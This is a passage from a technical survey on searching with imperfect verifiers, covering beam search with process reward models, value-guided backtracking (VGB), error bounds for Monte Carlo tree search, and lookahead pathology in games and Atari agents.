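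The remedy is to drop tokens with a low estimated probability before ranking the beginnings. The number of samples needed then grows roughly in proportion to C instead of C². The ideal threshold depends on the probability of the right token, which is unknown, so the paper also gives a practical rule based on the most frequent token.

The guarantee assumes that the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's responses is at most ε, and that its error on the best response is at most ε₀. It also makes a much stronger assumption about the base model. At every length, the beginning of the best response must have an average log-probability per token at least κ higher than that of any other beginning. This implies that the next token of the best response is always the most probable one. With the exact probabilities, one could therefore find the best response by taking the most probable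 token each time, without search or a verifier. But some such assumption is necessary. The paper gives an example without it in which a beam of width 1 loses the best response at least three-quarters of the time, however large N is.

For a response of L tokens and a large enough N, the bound is

regret ≤ L·e^(−N/(2CL²)) + (2C/b)·e^(−κ²N/(48C)) + ε₀ + 2√C̄ · ε.

C is now the largest value of 1/probability among the tokens of the best response, and C̄ is the product of these values over all its tokens. The first two terms bound the chance that the search loses the best response. Both vanish as N grows, and a wider beam also reduces the second. The other two terms come from the judge, and more samples or a wider beam don't reduce them.

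The last term grows very quickly with length. If every token of the best response has a probability of 80 percent and ε is 0.05, the term is 0.93 for 20 tokens and exceeds 1 from 21 tokens on, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. The paper proves that a loss on the order of √C̄ · ε is unavoidable on some problems. With an exact final check, both judge terms are zero and the bound becomes useful if the assumption about the base model holds.

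### Changing the judge and corrupting the scores

Experiments in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* help separate errors in guiding from errors in judging. The base model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the verifiers were a 7-billion-parameter PRM and a value model built from that PRM. Both verifiers were trained on mathematics problems, but only two of the five test sets were mathematical, and the others covered science, common sense and logic puzzles. Each beam search kept 5 partial solutions and sampled 5 continuations of each.

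| Method | MATH | ScienceQA | Average of five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 70.6 | 56.0 | 47.9 |
| Majority vote of 25 samples | 76.5 | 63.4 | 56.2 |
| Beam search with PRM, top-scoring answer | 77.4 | 44.8 | 46.0 |
| Beam search with PRM, majority vote | 78.4 | 62.1 | 57.0 |
| Beam search with value model, top-scoring answer | 80.1 | 64.8 | 58.7 |
| Beam search with value model, majority vote | 79.0 | 66.6 | 60.7 |
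| Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency | 81.1 | 70.3 | 63.1 |

Beam search with the process reward model (PRM) did worse on average than a single sample. Choosing the final answer by majority vote instead of by PRM score raised the average by 11 points, so the search had often kept right answers that the PRM then scored below a wrong one. At least outside mathematics, the PRM was much worse at choosing the final answer than at guiding the search.

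A PRM can also guide search badly when all its scores are right. On one competition problem, beam search kept writing out terms of a sequence, up to the twenty-first. Every line was correct and scored almost exactly 1, but none made progress toward a proof. The value model is meant to prevent this.

The paper's own method uses both verifiers and doesn't always choose the highest-scoring step. It samples a next step from the base model and accepts it with probability (V·Q)^α, where V is the PRM's score for the step, Q is the value model's estimate and α sets how much to trust them. If it rejects five candidates, it makes a weighted random choice among them. With α = 10, the setting in the table, it needed this fallback for about two-thirds of the steps. The method generates five solutions independently and takes a majority vote.

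To test how well the methods tolerate errors, the researchers added Gaussian noise to the verifiers' scores on 100 problems each from MATH, OlympiadBench and ScienceQA. They added it on the logit scale to keep the scores between 0 and 1. Accuracy generally fell as the noise increased, but the new method was comparatively stable, and its advantage over beam search was clearest on ScienceQA. With only 100 problems per set, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

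A related test increased the number of solutions and the number of candidates per step together, from 1 to 8. Beam search continued to perform well on MATH. With the PRM, its accuracy began to decline when both numbers reached about 5 on OlympiadBench and 3 on ScienceQA. This is consistent with Dalal and colleagues' warning that a wider search can do harm.

The paper also proves a bound that doesn't depend on the number of candidates. Suppose the logarithm of the verifier's score for a complete solution is never off by more than δ. If the program could sample exactly as intended, the error would change the probability of any outcome by at most tanh(αδ/2). For δ = 0.1, that is 5 percentage points with α = 1 and 46 points with α = 10. Errors in the step scores can add up, so ten steps that are each off by 0.1 can give δ = 1. With α = 10, the bound is then almost 100 points.

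Added noise is also a mild test, because it doesn't favor any particular kind of mistake. One ScienceQA problem asks whether "pink" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". The answer is yes, because "pink" falls between them alphabetically. A majority vote of unguided samples got this right. But the verifier gave higher scores to solutions that looked for a connection in meaning between "pink" and the guide words, and the guided search answered no.

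## How errors grow with length, and what backtracking repairs

Small errors in a verifier's step scores can add up over a long response until the program's output has little in common with what it should produce. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, show that this can happen even if every score is within 10 percent of the right value. They also prove that a program can avoid this by sometimes erasing steps it has written, provided an exact check scores the finished response.

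### Sampling instead of maximizing

Rohatgi and colleagues want to sample from the base model's distribution reweighted by reward, so that the probability of a response y is proportional to π(y) · R(y), where π(y) is its probability under the base model and R(y) is its reward. Suppose the base model writes one correct solution to the cookie problem 6 percent of the time, another 2 percent of the time, and is wrong otherwise. The target distribution then gives the two correct solutions probabilities of 75 and 25 percent. This keeps the variety of the base model's correct solutions, which would be lost by always returning the highest-scoring response.

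The value of a partial response, V*, is the average reward of the base model's completions of it. With exact values, a program can sample from the target distribution one step at a time. It chooses each step with probability proportional to the base model's probability for that step times the value of the resulting partial response. This works even though the values aren't an admissible heuristic.

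Maximizing the same exact values can fail badly. In one of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, set here to 40 bits, the base model writes random bits. A response that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last 20 bits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. A response that starts with 1 always earns 1/524,288, twice the average for responses that start with 0. Beam search with a width of 524,288 or less therefore drops every partial response that starts with 0 and earns 1/524,288, while a sample from the target distribution earns 1 a third of the time.

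### How a 10 percent error grows

Suppose the base model generates random strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is correct if it contains no c. The target is then a random string of a's and b's. The estimated value is 10 percent too high when the last letter is an a and exact otherwise. Stepwise sampling therefore generates an a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4 percent, instead of 50 percent.

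The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same response. In this example it depends only on how many a's each distribution produces. The expected excess of a's grows in proportion to the length H, but the natural spread in their number grows only with √H. The two distributions are therefore about 0.048·√H standard deviations apart, which gives these distances:

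| Length | Expected excess of a's | Standard deviation | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 16 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 238 | 50 | 0.98 |

Every string the program produces is still correct, because any string containing a c has an estimated value of zero. A final check would therefore find no errors, even though at 10,000 letters the program almost never produces a typical string from the target.

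The estimates can also be informative but late. In another example, the base model writes random bits, while the target makes each bit a 1 with probability 73 percent. The estimate for each partial response is the exact value of that response without its newest bit. It is always off by less than a factor of 2, but it doesn't depend on the newest bit, so stepwise sampling chooses every bit at random, just as the base model does. The estimate would help a program that could go back, because it shows whether the previous bit was a good choice.

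Neither failure can occur if the estimates are consistent, which Rohatgi and colleagues define to mean that the estimate for each partial response equals the average of the estimates for its one-step continuations, weighted by the base model's probabilities. (The term has a different meaning in A*.) Consistent estimates are the exact values for some slightly different reward, so stepwise sampling is exact for that reward. If the estimates are also within 10 percent of the correct values for the original reward, the distance from the target is at most 0.44 at any length. But training a value model by regression doesn't ensure that its estimates are consistent.

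### A random walk that can erase

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), generalizes a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum introduced in 1989 to sample solutions of combinatorial problems. It starts with a blank page. Let V̂ be the estimated value. At each partial response, the program gives every possible move a weight:

- Erasing the last step has weight V̂(current response).
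- Adding a step has weight (the base model's probability for the step) × V̂(response with that step added).

At each step, the program stays put with probability one half, which ensures that the walk converges to a stationary distribution. Otherwise it picks a move with probability proportional to the move's weight. It can't erase anything when the response is empty, and erasing is the only move available once the response is complete.

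An overestimate makes the program more likely to write a line, but also more likely to erase it. In the cookie problem, suppose the verifier gives the wrong first line "20 cookies in a batch" an estimate of 0.8, which is too high, but gives its continuations an average estimate of only 0.05. When the program moves from this line, it erases the line with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.05), or 94 percent. If "8 dozen" has an estimate of 0.6 and its continuations average 0.65, the program erases it only 48 percent of the time. In the letter example, the program erases an a in 51.2 percent of its moves from that letter, and a b in 48.8 percent.

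If all the estimates are exact, the weights for adding a step sum to the weight for erasing one. The program is then as likely to erase a step as to add one, so the length of the response goes up and down at random and takes on the order of H² moves to reach H.

### Why errors along the way cost only time

Suppose each partial response is linked to the responses one step longer, and each link has weight π · V̂, evaluated at the longer response. VGB's rule is equivalent to a random walk that follows each link with probability proportional to its weight. In the long run, the walk spends time at each response in proportion to the total weight of its links.

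A complete response y has only one link, to the response without its last step. If the program uses the true reward for complete responses, the weight of this link is π(y) · R(y), as in the target distribution. This weight doesn't depend on the estimates for partial responses, so however wrong those estimates are, the walk eventually spends time at complete responses in the right proportions.

The estimates do affect how long this takes. Suppose they are never wrong by more than a factor κ in either direction. The walk mixes slowly if it can get stuck in one branch of the tree, whose only exit is the link above the branch's first response. In the worst case, the weight of that link is too low by a factor κ while all the weights inside the branch are too high by κ. With true values, the link weights at each length inside the branch sum to the weight of the exit, and there are at most H lengths.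 From this, Rohatgi and colleagues calculate that the walk leaves any branch with a probability of at least 1/(4κ²H) per step, on average over the time it spends there. The time the walk needs is roughly the inverse square of this, which gives their main theorem. After a number of steps on the order of

κ⁴ · H² · log(1/δ),

ignoring logarithms of H and κ, the program is at a complete response with probability at least 1/(8κH). If it is, the distribution of that response is within δ of the target. If not, the program starts again.

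An error of up to a factor of 2 thus multiplies the number of steps by 16 at any length. For the letter example with 100 letters and δ = 0.01, the constants in the proof give roughly 14 million steps per run and an average of up to 880 runs. That is a lot of computation for 100 letters, but sampling whole strings until one contains no c would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts. Fewer runs are needed if the walk stays longer at complete responses.

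VGB's estimates play the same role as the heuristic in A*, where an optimistic heuristic causes wasted expansions but exact path costs determine which solution is chosen. VGB also tolerates pessimistic estimates, unless they are zero. It never generates a partial response whose estimate is zero, so it loses every correct answer that extends that response, just as A* loses a path when the heuristic is infinite.

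When a learned verifier also scores the complete responses, its errors on them still affect the result, but the effect doesn't grow with length. If those scores are within 10 percent of the true reward, no response is more than 21 percent too likely in the walk's long-run distribution.

### Which measures of error are enough

A limit on the ratio between the estimate and the true value is strict. If a partial response has no correct completion, its true value is zero, so the estimate must also be zero. Suppose the base model recovers from "6 dozen" once in 1,000 attempts and the verifier gives that line 0.7. Then κ is 700, κ⁴ is about 2.4 × 10¹¹, and the time bound is too large to be useful. The actual walk may be much faster, since the program will usually erase the line once its continuations score badly.

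Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a result for average errors, without assuming an exact final reward. It requires that V̂/V* and V*/V̂ each average at most κ over partial responses of each length drawn from the target distribution. Some branches may still have very bad estimates and delay the walk for a long time, so the guarantee is weaker. After on the order of κ⁶H⁵/δ⁴ steps, all but a share δ of the target's responses are at most 48Hκ²/δ times less likely than they should be. For 100 steps, κ = 1.1 and δ = 0.1, a typical response could be 58,000 times too rare. The bound is still polynomial in the length, whereas stepwise sampling can make half the target's responses exponentially rare.

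Developers usually train value models to minimize squared error on the base model's own samples, and a small error of this kind guarantees much less. Rohatgi and colleagues construct counterexamples for three conditions that look reasonable:

- **A small additive error.** Suppose only one string of 40 bits is right. An estimate of zero for every partial response up to 20 bits is wrong by at most one in a million, because the true values are that small. But the program has to guess the first 20 bits blindly, which takes hundreds of thousands of attempts, even if all later estimates are exact.
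- **A small average ratio under the base model.** The base model may rarely write the kind of beginning that the target requires. The average then hardly changes if all the estimates after such a beginning are useless.
- **A small mean-squared error in the logarithm of the value, under both the base model and the target.** After a certain first letter, the estimate can give every continuation the value of the right one. It is then accurate where the target usually goes, but it doesn't help the program find the way there.

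The last counterexample shows a difference from best-of-N. Huang and colleagues derived their bounds for best-of-N from a mean-squared error, which works when the program scores only whole responses. Over many steps, the program can reach partial responses that had little weight in that average. An additive error is acceptable if it is small compared with the base model's average reward on the problem and that average reward is known. The program can then add a small constant to every estimate, which satisfies the condition for the average-error theorem.

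### What the experiments found

Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the walk at the first complete response in their experiments, which saves time but isn't covered by the theorems. In the letter example, we can calculate that stopping early does little harm. The preference for a's nearly disappears except in the last few letters, and the distance from the target stays below 0.02 at every length.

One test used strings from the Dyck grammar, in which round and square brackets are correctly matched. The base model had seen mostly square brackets in training, and the program had to complete a string that began with 16 round ones. A trained value model scored both partial and complete responses. The table shows results for 3,000 responses per method. "Best of 8" samples eight candidates for the next symbol and keeps the one the value model scores highest.

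| Method | Correct | Different correct responses | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Stepwise sampling | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 at every symbol | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Best of 32 at every symbol | 92.6% | 1 | 544 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

VGB took 23 times as many steps as stepwise sampling. Best of 8 was more accurate with about a third of VGB's steps, but VGB produced more varied responses. Best of 8 found only 18 different correct responses, and best of 32 kept repeating a single one. With momentum, the program tends to keep adding or keep erasing, which avoids much of the back-and-forth.

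When an exact check scored the complete responses, VGB came closer to the target distribution than stepwise sampling for all 12 beginnings tested. Its average error in where the opening brackets fell was 0.25, compared with 0.39 for stepwise sampling. VGB with momentum had no such advantage. VGB needed an average of 416 steps, compared with 604 for sampling whole responses until one was right. But that simpler method gives exactly the right distribution, so VGB gained little on strings this short.

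The gain was clearer in an artificial task where the value model learned to recognize an error only one step after it occurred. Each response consisted of 8 to 10 blocks of bits. Stepwise sampling fails half the time in each block and has to start over, so it would need about 1,000 attempts to finish 10 blocks. VGB can erase the failed block and continue. After the early stages of the value model's training, VGB took less computing time than stepwise sampling, and the difference grew with response length.

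VGB had a modest advantage over stepwise sampling on Python test cases written by a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. It matched the target's distribution of lengths better, with an error of 70 against 92, a difference of about twice its standard error. The two methods were about equal in the types of objects they used and in variety.

The same model also wrote sentences without the letter "e". A common method blocks every token that contains the letter, but by then the model may have already written the start of a word that needs it. One sentence produced this way was about buying "hamburgars". GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, found VGB's sentences coherent more often than the blocking method's.

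### Erasing in any order

VGB can erase only the last step, so correcting an early mistake means erasing everything after it. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) removes this restriction. A masked diffusion model starts with every position blank and can fill in the positions in any order. The paper's walk can also blank out any position again, and is more likely to blank those whose removal raises the estimated value. With an exact final reward and value estimates accurate to within a factor κ, the number of steps again grows with κ⁴ and the square of the length. The new walk repaired faulty bracket strings 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 25.6 percent for VGB.

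They also compared the walk with best-of-16 at a similar computing budget. The table shows the percentage of successful responses. For molecules and DNA, success means a score in the top 5 percent of the base model's range.

| Task | Base model | Best-of-16 | Walk | Walk with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 92.9 | 99.3 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Drug-like molecules | 3.2 | 41.0 | 61.3 | 90.6 |
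| DNA that activates genes | 4.1 | 50.0 | 41.1 | 70.5 |
| Protein with a given structural part | 8.7 | 73.7 | 62.0 | 82.0 |

Without momentum, the walk beat best-of-16 only on molecules. The final reward also didn't always measure the real property exactly, because one trained model predicted the DNA's activity and another predicted the proteins' shape. The same predictions determined both the reward and the success rate, so the test couldn't detect sequences that merely exploit a predictor's errors.

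*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB is a special case of a more general random process that can return to earlier states. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (Jeon and Tao, 2026) adapts backtracking to models that generate images or robot movements by gradually removing noise. The program backtracks by adding noise instead of erasing a step. The exact final reward again determines the long-run distribution, and the verifier's errors affect only the speed. The bound on the speed uses an average error under the target distribution, but it assumes that every reward is above some positive minimum, which excludes tasks where a wrong answer gets zero reward.

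The step that adds noise must also be the exact reverse of the step that removes it, or the program must correct for the difference. Otherwise, the walk will settle on the wrong distribution even with a perfect verifier.

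## Monte Carlo tree search with a learned evaluation

Monte Carlo tree search keeps every branch it has opened, so it can return to a move that looked poor at first. But unless some of its simulations reach the end of the game, its choice depends entirely on learned estimates. More simulations average out some of the errors in these estimates, but not the errors that all the positions in a branch share. In some games, more search leads to worse decisions.

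### One simulation in the AlphaZero style

The selection rule described earlier uses only average results and visit counts. AlphaZero adds a prior P(s,a), the probability that its network gives to move a in position s before any search. Each simulation has four phases, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as follows:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly takes the move with the highest value of Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)), until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. N(s) is the total number of visits to the moves from s. This rule is known as PUCT.
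2. **Expansion.** It adds the new position to the tree.
3. **Evaluation.** The network estimates the value of the new position and gives a prior for each move. If the game is over, AlphaZero uses the actual result instead.
4. **Backup.** The program averages the value into Q for every move on the path. In a two-player game it reverses the value at each level, because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

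Suppose values are chances of winning, c is 1.25, and the program has run 16 simulations through a position with three moves:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 11 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| b | 0.3 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| c | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The next simulation tries b. If it ends in a position worth 0.3 to the player choosing the move, b's average falls to 0.44, and the following simulation tries a.

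After the simulations, the program usually plays the most visited move. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that the search improves on the network's own choice of moves because visits concentrate on the moves with the highest Q. This works only if the value estimates are accurate enough.

### How an average and a maximum treat the same error

Suppose a program solving a problem can continue with A or B, and each has four possible next lines. Every line after A is worth 0.6 and every line after B is worth 0.5. The network is right about all of them except one line after B, which it scores 0.8.

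| Backup rule | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.6 | 0.8 | B (wrong) |
| Average over equal visits | 0.6 | 0.575 | A (right) |

Averaging reduces the effect of the error, but it would reduce the effect of an accurate high evaluation just as much. If the line were truly worth 0.8, the search would choose correctly using the maximum but not the average.

The difference between taking the average and taking the maximum grows with the number of leaves, the positions at the ends of the tree. If 100 leaves have equal true values and independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ, their average is typically off by σ/10, while their maximum is too high by about 2.5σ. But if the network overrates all 100 by 0.2, both the average and the maximum are 0.2 too high.

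PUCT visits the line scored 0.8 more often than the others. Suppose it visits that line ten times and the other three once each. If the tree has a fixed depth and the line lies at the bottom, every visit returns the same 0.8, and the average for B rises to 0.73. With more visits, the average approaches the maximum of 0.8, and the error approaches its full size.

AlphaZero's tree has no fixed depth, so the nine later visits evaluate nine new positions beyond the overrated line. If the network values these correctly at 0.5, the average for B falls to 0.52. If it overrates them all by the same amount, the average is again 0.73. The search therefore corrects an isolated error, but not one that the network repeats in every position that follows.

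### A bound for a finite number of simulations

Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, prove a bound for a version of the search that always goes down exactly H levels before it consults the learned value function. After n simulations from state s, its estimate V̂ₙ(s) satisfies

| E[V̂ₙ(s)] − V*(s) | ≤ γ^H · ε₀ + O(n^(η−1)).

V*(s) is the exact value of the state, and ε₀ is the largest error of the learned value function at any state. The discount γ, which must be below 1, makes a reward t steps away count γ^t times as much as an immediate one. The setting η is at least 1/2 and below 1. With the best choice, η = 1/2, the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many simulations.

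The first term comes from looking ahead one step at a time. The exact value of a state is the maximum, over all actions, of the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. If the estimates for the next states are off by at most ε₀, each action's total is off by at most γε₀, and so is the maximum. After H steps, the error is at most γ^H · ε₀. The second term covers random rewards and visits to inferior actions. Its hidden constant depends on the depth, the number of actions and how close the best actions are in value.

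More simulations shrink only the second term. The first shrinks with a deeper tree or a better value function, and depth helps little if the discount is close to 1:

| Discount γ | Share of ε₀ left at depth 10 | Share left at depth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% |

AlphaZero's reward is +1 or −1 at the end of the game, with no discounting (γ = 1). The theorem doesn't cover this case, and even if it did, the first term of the bound would stay at ε₀ however deep the search went. If the network evaluates a lost position as a near-certain win, its error is nearly 2, and the bound then allows almost any estimate. Even very strong Go engines misjudge some positions this way, and have lost to opponents trained to exploit them.

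The bound also counts errors in either direction at any leaf, whereas in A* only overestimates of cost on an optimal path can do harm. A fixed-depth search never replaces its leaf estimates with measured results, so its final evaluation depends partly on the value function.

The theorem is also limited to the average estimate over many runs of the search, and doesn't cover a single run or the quality of the chosen move. It assumes that each action has a predictable result. It also requires an exploration bonus proportional to t^(1/4)/√s, where t counts the visits to the state and s the visits to the action. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, used √t/s, which is similar, but the theorem doesn't cover it. Kocsis and Szepesvári published a convergence proof for the standard bonus, √(log t / s), in 2006, but Shah, Xie and Xu show that the proof is incomplete because it treats results as independent,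 although the search chooses each action based on earlier results.

Repeated training can reduce ε₀ itself. Shah, Xie and Xu alternate between searching from randomly chosen states and fitting a new value function to the results. For states described by d numbers, the number of samples needed to reduce the largest error to ε grows roughly as 1/ε^(4+d). When d is 10, halving the error takes about 16,000 times as many samples. The proof can control the largest error, not just the average, because it assumes that similar states have similar values. This assumption can fail in Go, where moving a single stone can decide the game.

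### Searching to the end of the game

A different guarantee applies if the search can reach finished games and uses their actual results. The learned values then only guide the search, which finds the best move with enough simulations even if the network is poor. In the discounted case, this follows from the bound, because ε₀ is zero when every leaf is a finished game with a known result, and only the second term is left.

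This can take a very long time. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) cites a proof by Coquelin and Munos that the number of simulations the standard search needs may grow faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

A bad prior alone can long delay the first visit to a winning move. In *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020), the program counts an untried move as a loss. Suppose the winning move has a prior of 0.001, the favorite move has an average value of 0.5, and a loss counts as 0. With c fixed at 1.25, PUCT first tries the winning move when 1.25 × 0.001 × √N(s) exceeds about 0.5, which takes about 160,000 visits to that position. If the prior is zero, PUCT never tries the move.

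MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, lacks this guarantee. It learns a model of the game instead of using the rules, and according to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), its search uses the network's estimate even for finished games. A search for written solutions also lacks this guarantee if a process reward model (PRM) scores the finished solutions.

### Why looking further ahead can hurt

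Before Monte Carlo methods, most game programs used minimax. They searched to a fixed depth, evaluated the positions there, and worked backward, taking the highest value on their own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. Almost everyone assumed that a deeper search gave better moves. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Don Beal analyzed a simple mathematical model of minimax in 1980 and was surprised to find that the values it passed up the tree were somewhat less trustworthy than the original estimates. Researchers use the term lookahead pathology for cases where deeper search leads to worse decisions.

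Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, demonstrated pathology in a game that Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose. The board is a grid of random 1s and 0s. One player cuts it in half vertically and discards a half, the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square is left. If it is a 1, the player who moved last wins. A natural way to evaluate a position is to count the remaining 1s.

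In games with up to 7 moves left, Nau calculated that the chance of choosing a winning move tended to rise with search depth. As games got longer than that, it became more common for deeper search to lower the chance, until the search got close to the end of the game. A search that reaches the end always chooses correctly. The chance fell even though the count becomes much more accurate near the end.

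A short calculation shows how errors grow in such a game. Give every position two possible moves, and make the final results independent, with a proportion of wins that keeps the game fair. A position is lost for the player to move only if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. If the program misjudges either of them, it takes the lost position for a win. When errors are small, a full round, one move by each player, multiplies them by about 1.53. Suppose the evaluation is wrong about 10 percent of the positions at any depth, and the program must choose between a winning and a losing move:

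| Levels searched beyond the two moves | Chance of choosing the winning move |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 6 | 75% |
| 8 | 69% |
| 10 | 63% |

To avoid pathology in this model, the evaluation's accuracy would have to improve faster than the errors grow. Pearl reached a similar conclusion. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson 2013, dating from 1985) gives Pearl's threshold as an improvement of more than 50 percent at each successive level. That is stricter than the calculation here, where the growth is per round.

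Few evaluations improve that fast, but in games such as chess, deeper search also finds more positions whose result is certain. Pearl suggested that these exact values counteract the errors, and Abramson tested the idea. He modified the evaluation for Pearl's game to recognize some forced wins, such as a full row of 1s, and had programs play 100 random games at each search depth. The improved evaluation eliminated the pathology in every setting where the plain count had shown it. In one setting where the plain count was weak but not pathological, a player searching 10 levels deep in a 12-level game won 66 of 100 games with the plain count and 90 with the improved evaluation.

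Later research by Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, brought the explanations together. As Nguyen and Ramanujan summarize it, three conditions make pathology worse:

- **Many possible moves.** There are more replies to misjudge at each level.
- **Little similarity between nearby positions.** In chess, a player who is far ahead usually stays ahead for the next few moves, so misjudging one reply rarely matters. In Pearl's game, neighboring positions can easily have opposite results.
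- **A coarse evaluation.** If it has only a few possible values, many moves tie and the program has to choose among them at random.

Nau and colleagues found situations where deeper search leads to worse decisions, known as pathology, in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle. Wilson, Parker and Nau argue in *Error Minimizing Minimax* that even games that benefit from deeper search overall probably contain branches that don't.

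Pathology can also occur without an opponent. In *Thinking Too Much*, Luštrek and Bulitko tested an agent on 1,000 route-finding problems on maps from a computer game. The agent looked d steps ahead, walked to the most promising state at that distance and searched again. In 92.8 percent of the problems, at least one increase in d between 1 and 10 made the route longer. Much of this was due to walking all d steps before searching again. When the agent searched after every step, the figure fell to 39.8 percent.

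One of their explanations goes against the usual advice for A*, which is to use an admissible heuristic, one that never overestimates. Unlike A*, the agent commits to a path before it has measured all of it. It goes to the state with the lowest estimated total cost, so it favors states whose cost is underestimated, and a deeper search finds more of them. Luštrek and Bulitko replaced the admissible heuristic with one that overestimated by as much as the original underestimated. The routes became 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter, although 86.2 percent of the problems were still pathological. They needed the exact distances to build this heuristic, so it isn't a practical method.

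### Pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

Nguyen and Ramanujan looked for the same effect in Monte Carlo tree search, using artificial games with a parameter they call the critical rate. In a position that the player to move can win, one randomly chosen move always keeps the win. Each of the other moves loses it with a probability equal to the critical rate. At a rate of 0 every move keeps the win, and at a rate of 1 only one does.

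Averaging can hide the right move in these games even if the evaluation is perfect. Take a critical rate of 1 and two moves per position, and suppose that move A wins and move B loses. The table counts the positions won for the first player at different depths:

| Moves from the start | Positions in each branch | Won after A | Won after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 32 | 22 | 21 |
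| 8 | 128 | 86 | 85 |
| 10 | 512 | 342 | 341 |

A's branch has one more won position than B's at every level. If the search explores the tree evenly, the deepest levels dominate the average, and the order in which it happens to visit them can outweigh this one-position lead. Minimax with the same perfect evaluation would choose A at any depth. Averaging protects against independent errors, but here it removes the information the search needs.

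Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that this pathology occurs at a critical rate of 1 if the exploration constant c is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)), where N is the number of simulations. For N = 100, this bound is about 330, far above the usual values of c near 1. But in their experiments, pathology often appeared at much lower values of c.

They generated 500 games of depth 50 for each setting and ran between 10 and 100,000 simulations per decision. To imitate a realistic evaluation, they drew the values of won and lost positions from the scores that Stockfish, a chess engine, gives to real positions of each kind. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions for every exploration constant, number of moves and evaluation they tried. At 0.9, the effect depended on the setting and was strongest with many moves and a lot of exploration. At 0.5, it was almost absent.

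High critical rates also occur in chess, where Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated a rate above 0.9 in 40 to 50 percent of the positions they sampled. But the rate in chess varies from position to position, while in the artificial games it is constant. The experiments also used the older selection rule without priors. A good prior would keep the search from exploring evenly, so the results may not carry over to AlphaZero. It is still an open question whether the pathology occurs in real games, and Nguyen and Ramanujan advise plotting performance against the number of simulations before relying on the method.

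### Searching with values learned without search

Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) found in *Improve Agents without Retraining* that search can make a trained agent worse at Atari games. Each agent had learned to play without looking ahead and had a network that estimated the future score after every possible action. Hallak and colleagues added an exhaustive search, up to four steps deep, that used an exact simulator of the game and passed the highest value up the tree.

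In many cases, letting an agent see the real consequences of its actions lowered its scores, sometimes to the level of random play, even though this information should have improved its play. The largest drop came from looking just one step ahead.

An example from Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to hit a ball, shows why. The ball was dropping to the left, and the agent without search correctly preferred to move left. With one step of search, the agent compared the network's value estimates for the states that followed each action. The network had often trained on the state after moving left and gave it a suitably low value, because the agent was about to lose. It had rarely trained on the other states and overestimated their values, so the agent moved right. The agents with and without one step of search chose the same action in only 18 percent of states in Breakout and 2 percent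 in Frostbite.

Hallak and colleagues model this with Gaussian errors. After the action that the original agent prefers, the errors have standard deviation σ_o. After all other actions they have a larger one, σ_e. With A actions and a search depth of d, taking the maximum inflates the unfamiliar branches more than the familiar one, by approximately

√(2 log A) · (σ_e √d − σ_o √(d−1)) − (σ_e − σ_o)/2.

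For σ_o = 1, σ_e = 2 and d = 2, the difference is 2.5 with 4 actions and 3.9 with 18. Search did the most harm in Frostbite, which has 18 actions. The beam-width formula of Dalal and colleagues extends the 2021 argument to language models but leaves out the difference between σ_o and σ_e that makes search harmful here.

The remedy is to subtract the extra inflation, multiplied by the discount γ^d, from the values of the unfamiliar branches. The program can estimate σ_o and σ_e during the search from how much the network's estimate for an action changes after one real step. With this correction, scores rose steadily with depth. At depth 4 they were often more than double those of the original agents, and in BeamRider they were about five times as high. Hallak and colleagues also tuned a multiplier for the correction, so the formula alone doesn't account for the whole gain. In Asteroids, search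 worked equally well without the correction.

The problem doesn't arise if the agent uses search during training, because the network then learns from the states that the search leads to. After two days of training, agents that searched one step ahead scored 2,093 in Asteroids, and those that searched four steps ahead scored 17,929. AlphaZero also trains with search, which may be one reason more search usually helps it.

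### Tree search for mathematical reasoning

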